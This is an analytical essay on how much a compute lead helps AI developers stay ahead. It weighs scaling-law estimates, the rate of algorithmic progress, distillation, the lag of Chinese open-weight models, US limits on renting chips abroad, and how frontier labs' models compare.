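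Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. They base this on the best-scoring model of the first period, Llama 2 70B with 30.2%, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5 with 84.6%. Compute accounts for 77% of the first model's predicted performance and 88% of the second's. Performance rose by 2.5 in log-odds between the two models. The almost 5,000-fold growth in compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the developer 0.3. The residual subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than predicted from its compute and developer. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without superior access to compute.

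The 5,000-fold increase in compute explains why models improved between 2023 and 2025. It explains less about the differences between rivals in the same year, whose compute rarely differs by even tenfold. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and almost half of the variation is specific to the individual model. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency perform as well as models at the 10th percentile would with 41 times more compute. A single inefficient model can therefore easily cancel out a developer's tenfold lead in compute.

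The compute figures are weak for the largest models, where they matter most, because developers rarely publish them. Sixteen of the models therefore rely on outside estimates. The figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly eight times what Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, which Epoch considered the largest run at the time. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute would account for at most 2.2 of the 2.5 points under the same coefficient. That is still most of the increase, and compute also remained the main driver when Mertens and colleagues dropped the outside estimates.

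They repeated the analysis on a mathematics benchmark, MATH Level 5, and found that compute's share at the frontier was 75% at the start and 73% at the end. A more serious limitation is that they left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute spent on reasoning. When they included these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. Frontier models are now mostly reasoning models, so the 80–90% figure applies to an earlier generation.

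### The case that the advantage shrinks

Thompson is also an author of a paper that reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both get 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and both have methods that become 2.8 times as efficient. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. If both start with *C*₀, the gap in loss after *t* years is:

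*A* × [(3.9^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155) − (14^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155)]

*A* is again a constant. By their formula, the gap widens for about 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero, because the leader soon has little reducible loss left to remove while the meek developer still has plenty. Their exponent of 0.155 comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' uncorrected fit. The corrected value of 0.178 slightly helps their case by moving the peak to about 2.9 years.

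Their conclusion depends much more on the assumption that a small gap in loss means a small gap in capability. To support it, Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into scores on MMLU, an older version of the test above. No model in their data scored above 80%, so their curve levels off there and every developer eventually reaches the same ceiling. This convergence reflects the limits of the test more than the capabilities of the models. When they assume that a model must get every step of a multi-step task right, the leader's advantage lasts longer.

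According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki goes further and argues that as models approach the floor, ever smaller reductions in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. He offers no way to test this, but Gundlach and colleagues accept a version of it. For example, very few tokens in a large body of text involve arithmetic, so a model that learns arithmetic lowers its average loss only slightly. A small advantage can also decide who wins a competition.

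They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. At 95% confidence, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. That is 83 tokens for the models of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP above, and 126 for 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. The gap is getting harder to see, as they argue, but an ideal observer could still detect it within a paragraph. An AI agent on a long task may produce many thousands of tokens, so small differences can add up.

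Two other assumptions are doubtful. The formula holds for a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models trained with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data. They also assume that the meek developer gets every improvement in methods as soon as the leader does, but Mertens and colleagues found that part of the efficiency gains stays within companies.

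The historical data do not settle the matter. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models at any price. That helps customers, but it doesn't show that developers with little training compute are catching up, because a cheap model may come from a developer with an enormous amount of compute. For developers with little, they had only parameter counts. They call these data inconclusive and say that the gap looks constant or even growing.

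### Longer tasks and months of lead

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the agents complete half the time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that the time horizon is a function of effective compute. They infer that this function is a power law because time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025.

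The estimate comes from comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, because models in each family were built with the same methods. The Llama models were tested on METR's tasks, while Qwen's time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. Time horizon grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.454, so ten times more compute makes it about 2.8 times as long. The fit is good over four orders of magnitude of compute, but it relies on only two families of models, and the curve flattens slightly at the highest levels of compute.

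Compute also improves models indirectly, because developers use it for the experiments that lead to better methods. OpenAI's total R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so a tenfold increase in R&D compute coincided with a roughly tenfold increase in time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons will too. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they forecast that models will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. They assume that compute for experiments is the bottleneck to better methods, and that AI researchers cannot compensate for a shortage.

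In a race, the most useful way to measure a capability gain is by how long the frontier takes to advance by the same amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale. Epoch AI uses the same scale, with different units, for the ECI. Within three generations of Llama models, ten times more training compute raised capability by an average of 0.39 units. The frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, so the gain equaled about eight months of progress, or six to ten months depending on the generation. By the same calculation, OpenAI's 50% lead over Anthropic in total compute at the end of 2025 would equal about six weeks of progress if both put the same share into training.

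| Measure | Threefold compute | Tenfold compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 18% lower | 34% lower | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro score, starting from 50% | 59% (56% for larger models) | 69% (61% for larger models) | Mertens and colleagues |
| Length of tasks completed half the time | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Time ahead if the frontier advances 0.55 units a year | 4 months | 8 months | Ho and colleagues |

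Whether a lead lasts also depends on the measure. Suppose two developers both multiply their compute every year and one always has ten times as much as the other. The leader's advantage in loss will shrink towards zero, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, while its advantage in log-odds will stay the same. Its advantage in hours of work will grow. When the rival's model can do one-hour tasks, the leader's can do tasks of 2.8 hours, and when the rival's reaches 100 hours, the leader's will be at 280. Customers with simple questions will eventually notice no difference between the two models, but the difference will become more and more noticeable to customers who want to hand over whole projects.

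Tenfold compute is equivalent to fewer months of progress when the whole field is advancing faster. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in April 2024 to about 0.69 units a year, and at that rate tenfold compute is equivalent to less than seven months of progress.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The estimates above mostly describe the returns to pretraining. Reinforcement learning initially gave much higher returns. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. The gain on GPQA Diamond is 1.3 in log-odds, more than Mertens and colleagues found for ten times more pretraining compute, though on a different test. Epoch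 AI believes the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used the same compute for more pretraining.

In a second example, reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%.

These returns partly reflect that reinforcement learning is a new method applied on a small scale. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If a developer uses a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, one tenfold increase makes the two equal. After that, reinforcement learning compute cannot grow much faster than the developer's total compute.

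*METR Time Horizons* uses this argument to explain why time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold before, although compute costs did not grow any faster. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The acceleration is a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' model, which ties time horizon growth to compute growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds an acceleration in the ECI, whose growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models. But slower gains from reinforcement learning need not slow overall progress, since OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026.

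The pretraining law cannot predict how far the returns from reinforcement learning will go, because reinforcement learning can raise capability while the loss stays the same. The returns also depend on having tasks that a developer can grade. In *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas said that reinforcement learning had conclusively reached expert level only in competitive programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A developer with ten times the compute but no better tasks may gain little from the extra compute.

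The two kinds of training may also reinforce each other. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training works only on a strong pretrained model, and Pachocki says reinforcement learning brings out abilities that pretraining has already created. If this is right, studies that look only at pretrained models underestimate the value of a larger run. A rival could still catch up cheaply while reinforcement learning was a small part of the training cost, but this gets harder as its share grows.

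A developer can also improve answers by letting a finished model reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that inference compute can replace training compute, so that a model with half the training compute performs as well if it uses twice the inference compute for each answer. Returns to inference compute would then diminish as returns to training compute do, though the researchers warn that inference compute might be different in kind. The developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning with every answer. Separate answers can run on separate chips, so a large fleet is valuable for this even if the developer never uses most of it for a single training run.

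## Can rivals with less compute catch up through better methods?

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute cannot match the leader's best model using the same methods. But methods improve, so a given level of capability takes less training compute each year, and the smaller developer's compute is usually growing too. It can therefore reach the leader's present level later, and the benefit of the leader's extra compute is having reached that level sooner.

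### From a compute lead to a lead in time

Suppose the leader trains a model with compute *C* while a rival can afford only *C*/*k*. The methods open to the rival become *a* times as efficient every year, and the compute it can put into one run grows *c*-fold. After *t* years, the rival's effective compute by today's standard is (*C*/*k*) × (*ac*)^*t*. It catches up with the leader's old model when this equals *C*, which happens after

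*t* = ln *k* / ln(*ac*) years

For a tenfold gap (*k* = 10), the formula gives these lags:

| Yearly improvement in methods (*a*) | Rival's compute stays flat | Rival's compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

A leader's head start grows only with the logarithm of its compute advantage, so adding compute extends it slowly. If each year methods improve threefold and the rival's compute grows fourfold, a leader that doubles its advantage from ten times to twenty times stays ahead for only 3.3 months longer.

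By the time a rival matches the leader's model, the leader has a better one. If both developers' compute grows at the same rate, the rival stays the same number of months behind. If the leader triples its compute every year while the rival doubles its own, and methods improve threefold a year for both, the lag grows by almost three months with each year's models.

The formula also assumes that the rival starts with methods as good as the leader's. If the leader has secret methods that make its compute three times as effective, a tenfold gap becomes thirtyfold, and the lag in the threefold, fourfold case rises from 11 months to 16. The formula also ignores training time, although a real run takes months. *k* is the ratio between two training runs, which can be much smaller than the ratio between two fleets if the rival commits a larger share of its chips to one model.

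### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of *a* differ by a factor of twenty. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the standard reference is a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors. That paper found that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2023. That period predates reasoning models, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

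In their 2025 paper on the common capability scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that a year of better methods was worth about a sixfold increase in compute. They measured the contribution of compute within the Llama families and subtracted it from the scores of other models. The remainder, due to methods, rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models. Multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units, so the yearly gain from methods equals that from multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

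The 0.168 is the weak point because it averages only three model families. The first two generations of Llama give annual gains of fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. When they followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

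The highest estimate comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It measures only how quickly the training compute needed to match a level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the author identified the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. MIRI reports a median decline of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold decline over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

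Critics objected that inefficient models account for this result. The developers of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B are widely thought to have made up for weak methods with a lot of compute. When a model like that is the first to reach a capability level, the next competent model looks like a leap in efficiency. Rerunning the analysis without those two models lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, so the objection explains only part of the high figure. But results for single capability levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which makes any average fragile. Later models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks in the index, and reasoning models spend extra compute on every answer, which this method doesn't count.

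The MIRI figures of 16-fold and 60-fold cover more than better methods, because they also include any gains a later model makes by learning from an earlier model's outputs. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew had been trained this way. The range of 3 to 6 is more suitable for a rival that works from its own ideas and published research, but the true value is probably higher for one that also uses the leader's models.

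### Why some methods favour the largest developers

Some important improvements in methods are worth more in larger training runs, but all these estimates treat an improvement as equally valuable at every scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses the Transformer as an example. This is the design behind today's language models, and it replaced an older type of network in 2017 and 2018. Suppose the Transformer was *N* times as efficient as its predecessor at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A researcher comparing the two dates would record an additional tenfold improvement in methods, even if nobody had invented anything in between. That improvement would have come from using more compute, so a small developer would not have benefited from it.

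The Chinchilla correction worked the same way. Under the older rule, each tenfold increase in compute made the model 5.5 times as large, when about 3.2 times would have been best. If both rules give the same model size at some small amount of compute, the older rule makes the model 1.7 times the best size after one tenfold increase and more than five times the best size after three. The correction therefore helped Google far more than it helped a university laboratory.

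Rivals take longer to catch up when methods bring larger gains at larger scale. If a method's benefit doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a leader with ten times a rival's compute has twenty times its effective compute. If the rival's compute stays flat and its methods improve threefold each year, it then needs 2.7 years to catch up instead of 2.1.

The essay argues that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes gains from better data and engineering. As a check, the essay uses nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and costs 600 times less to train. The author guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, which leaves a hundredfold gain over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a rival with flat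 compute would take three and a half years to close a tenfold gap.

The essay's figures are rough, because its author wrote it quickly and has never trained a language model. But it identifies a real source of error in estimates from inside the companies, such as the roughly fourfold annual gain that Dario Amodei suggested in 2025. When a company buys more chips, its utilisation may drop from 60% to 40% until engineers bring it back up. Someone who counts the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in methods, and also counts all the new chips, has counted the same computation twice. In the lag formula, this would make *a* too high and the lag too short.

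### Inventing and copying

A rival can do better than the formula suggests if it improves its methods faster than the leader does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways of doing this: inventing new methods, copying the leader's, and training on the output of the leader's models. These narrow the gap only if they help the smaller developer more than the larger one.

A shortage of compute encourages invention. DeepSeek developed a way of storing a conversation in much less memory and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A developer with small training runs also loses less if a risky idea fails. More recently, Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, redesigned how information passes between the layers of Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, in The Indian Express, gives the company's figure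 for the gain, about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, which came out in July 2025, a year before K3. That is a good gain from one year's work on architecture, but by itself it is smaller than the threefold annual gain that the 2024 paper found for the whole field.

Larger developers have more compute for testing whether new ideas work at scale. They also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI notes that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, and concludes that developers with more compute probably have an advantage in inventing new methods.

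Copying a method takes less time and compute than inventing it. Even just knowing that something is possible helps a rival decide where to put its effort. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, it revealed only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar system using about half the computation, though it scored 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90%. After OpenAI released o1, several developers had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a very speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

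A rival benefits from a copied method only after training a new model with it. If training takes three months, the leader gains three months, plus the time the rival spent working out the details. Large developers copy too, and small ones make this easy by publishing their work. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend several times as much on experiments as on final runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. Rivals also can't copy everything, since Mertens and colleagues found that some efficiency gains stay within a company.

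### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's answers is the most promising of the three routes for a smaller developer. The industry calls this distillation, though the word originally meant training on the stronger model's full set of probabilities for each token. The smaller developer sends the stronger model many tasks, collects its answers and often its reasoning, and trains its own model to produce the same text. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error that led to those answers.

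DeepSeek tested how much of R1's ability it could pass on to much smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It used 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens in all, which is tiny beside the trillions of tokens in pretraining. Epoch AI gives the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
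|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled Qwen model kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on the harder AIME. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%, it had learned very little. The MATH result alone would suggest that distillation saves a factor of a hundred or more in pretraining compute, while the GPQA Diamond result suggests a factor of several. Distillation also did not replace the pretraining Alibaba had already done on the Qwen models.

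Evidence on broader ability is limited. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers made several changes besides distillation. OpenAI's small models are probably distilled from its large ones, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. The gap is clearer on the ECI, where Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5 mini at 145.6.

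Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but does not close it, and that the three routes together probably do not close it either. It says a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this. If distillation makes a rival's compute go four times as far, a tenfold gap becomes a 2.5-fold gap. Under the lag formula, this cuts the lag from 11 months to a little over four, assuming that each year methods improve threefold and the rival's compute grows fourfold.

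Distillation cannot eliminate a rival's lag, because the rival can only distil a model it has access to and then has to train its own. The leader can lengthen that lag by keeping its best model in-house or selling it only to selected customers. Distillation also does not replace large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer that relies on distillation can therefore follow the leader closely, but it needs something else to overtake it.

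Chinese developers appear to use distillation on a large scale. Anthropic accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through at least 10 million exchanges, which might amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. In September 2026, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The White House has alleged that Moonshot built Kimi K3 with the help of Anthropic's Fable model and restricted Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation and credits its new architecture.

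In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi argues that distillation clearly explains some of K3's ability but nowhere near all of it, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and performs about as well as one would expect of a Kimi model that size. The effect of recent countermeasures is better evidence that distillation matters. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the two Chinese companies' work. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

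### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

The best test of this is how far developers with less compute lag behind. Most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies, so measurements of open-weight models are mostly measurements of Chinese ones. These companies are short of compute. In 2025, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on it.

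Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' average lag behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025. From January 2026 the lag was four months, or 8 points on the ECI, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as a slight widening. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. By this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

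The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot can rent, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to be the only reason a developer lags.

A lag of three or four months is much shorter than the 9 to 11 months that the formula gives for a tenfold compute gap with *a* between 3 and 6 and fourfold growth. The mismatch is even clearer in individual models. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it scored 142.0 on the ECI. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 with about an eighth of the compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. Better methods alone would explain K2.5's result only if they improved roughly 170-fold a year. K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which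 Epoch AI speculatively estimates used 86 times as much compute.

The compute figures for the closed models are uncertain, but hardly by enough to make the simple formula hold. Some Chinese developers probably had more efficient methods than their American rivals from the start, at least for final runs. Grok 4 was an inefficient model. Distillation explains some of the remaining discrepancy, and training aimed at well-known benchmarks may also explain some of it.

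Benchmarks that developers cannot see support this last explanation. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on nine public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on eight private ones. The longer lag is close to the nine months or so that the formula gives for a tenfold gap with sixfold improvement in methods. Lags in particular skills also tend to exceed the overall figure. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and one of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test based on furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

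Whether the lag is growing depends on the measure. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months in September 2026, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in roughly a year. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that the best open model was then only three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. The gap widened partly because of new American models and partly because the index changed its tests, and a lead can evidently look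 much larger on new tests than on familiar ones.

### The US limits on rented chips

Chinese developers' lag also depends on *c*, the growth of their own compute, and in November 2026 the US government moved to restrict that growth. Since the early 2020s, American rules had barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. Renting them abroad seemed legal, and data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and neighbouring countries grew to meet the demand, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The Commerce Department had said in its guidance that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules.

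A new US rule, in effect since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together if they share resources or workloads, so a developer cannot avoid the limit by spreading one job over many small sites. The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed long ago. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote computing used to train models for Chinese companies.

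The unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 at 8 bits this is about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At 30% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, which is about what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train its December 2025 model, V3.2. A Chinese developer could still rent enough chips without a licence to repeat a final training run of that size, but not to train a much larger model in the same time.

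Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times quotes a person familiar with the company as saying that the usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more if it loses all overseas access. Capacity in China could not make up the shortfall, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.

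Releasing a model every twelve months instead of every six would raise Moonshot's average lag, as Raschka measures it, by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before. The lag grows by a month for each month without a release, so on average it is three months longer than on release day when releases are six months apart, and six months longer when they are twelve months apart.

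The company would probably be further behind, because it would also have less compute for each model. The rival that has cut a tenfold gap to 2.5-fold through distillation, with methods improving threefold a year, lags by a little over four months. If its compute stops growing, the lag rises to ten months. If it also loses the benefit of distillation, the lag is 2.1 years. Tom's Hardware forecasts a milder change, with the Chinese lag growing from between three and six months to about nine.

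Restrictions on distillation and on renting chips affect different stages of training. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the measures against distillation to hurt sooner because they affect the post-training of intermediate releases. Limits on renting chips matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

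How much the rule will restrict access is still uncertain. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently assuming it lacked that authority.

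The effect will also differ between companies. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors. He expects to know in 2027 whether these systems can sustain long training runs at performance close to that of Western developers. If they can, the rule will have delayed Chinese developers for a time and given them a strong reason to stop depending on American chips.

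## Have the developers with the most compute had the best models?

The developers with the most compute usually had the best models in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most compute of any developers at the end of 2025. The two companies also set every record that Epoch AI lists on its capabilities index, the ECI, from September 2024 to the middle of 2025. The first was OpenAI's o1-mini, with 136.6 points, and OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for a few weeks in spring 2025 with 144.6, until OpenAI's o3 reached 147.1.

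But OpenAI did not set these records with giant training runs. The extra training that produced o1 was probably small, and GPT-4.5, the company's largest run of the period, never held the record. A clean test of the value of compute would compare two developers with the same methods and staff but different numbers of chips. The closest substitute is to compare models released at about the same time with very different amounts of compute.

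### Large runs that disappointed

| Model | Date | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | At most 5 × 10²⁶ if Grok 4 was the largest run; 4 × 10²⁷ in Mertens and colleagues' data | 137 (Anthropic's version) |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Previewed April 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 148 |
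| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6 × 10²⁴ | At least 148 |

Most of these compute figures are outside estimates. The GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 figures come from Epoch AI's compute ratios between models, and the Behemoth figure comes from the model's size and training data.

GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same week. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Claude scored 140.5 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 may have used up to 15 times as much compute, or 120 times by the higher estimate. The comparison favours Claude somewhat, because Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

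A good rival explanation for GPT-4.5's low score is that it lacked the reinforcement learning that makes a reasoning model. It succeeded as a pretraining run, with a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. At that rate, the larger run was worth about 15 months of progress. GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later, had a similar loss, as thezvi notes. GPT-4.5 also scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, but o1 had already scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o for a small fraction of the cost.

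OpenAI then used a smaller pretraining run for GPT-5 and relied more on reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5, but by Epoch AI's measure the improvement was as large as a normal year's progress at the frontier.

xAI spent far more on a single model. Grok 4 came out roughly level with o3, which was three months older, and a month later GPT-5 passed it with about an eighth of the compute. As with Grok 3, the usual explanation is that xAI made up for weaker methods with more chips. This counts partly in favour of scale, since xAI was founded only in 2023 and had joined the leading group within two years. Compute bought it a place near the front, but no lead.

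Llama 4 Behemoth's 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data imply about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, close to the estimate for GPT-5, but Meta postponed the model's release after previewing it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* attributes Meta's record to dysfunction and turnover among its leaders. Written in the second quarter of 2026, it counts five companies that had been able to spend the billions a leading model costs, and judges that three of them were not succeeding despite the spending. In September, Meta presented Muse Wonder, which it called its first frontier model, according to Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026). By then Meta had set up a new laboratory and expected capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year.

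Microsoft's pretraining can be compared unusually directly with OpenAI's, because Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test text with the same tokenizer. MAI-2's loss was 0.819, which thezvi's account puts in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has a better (lower) loss of 0.761. Microsoft is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, but Epoch AI does not know how much compute it gives to its own models, so the case shows only that owning many data centres is not enough to have the best model.

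### Anthropic against OpenAI

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Yet in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 174 points, five more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that lead equaled roughly four months of progress. Within days, Epoch AI reported that the new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level. On Anthropic's own index, Fable 5.2 is ahead by 179.4 to 176.4.

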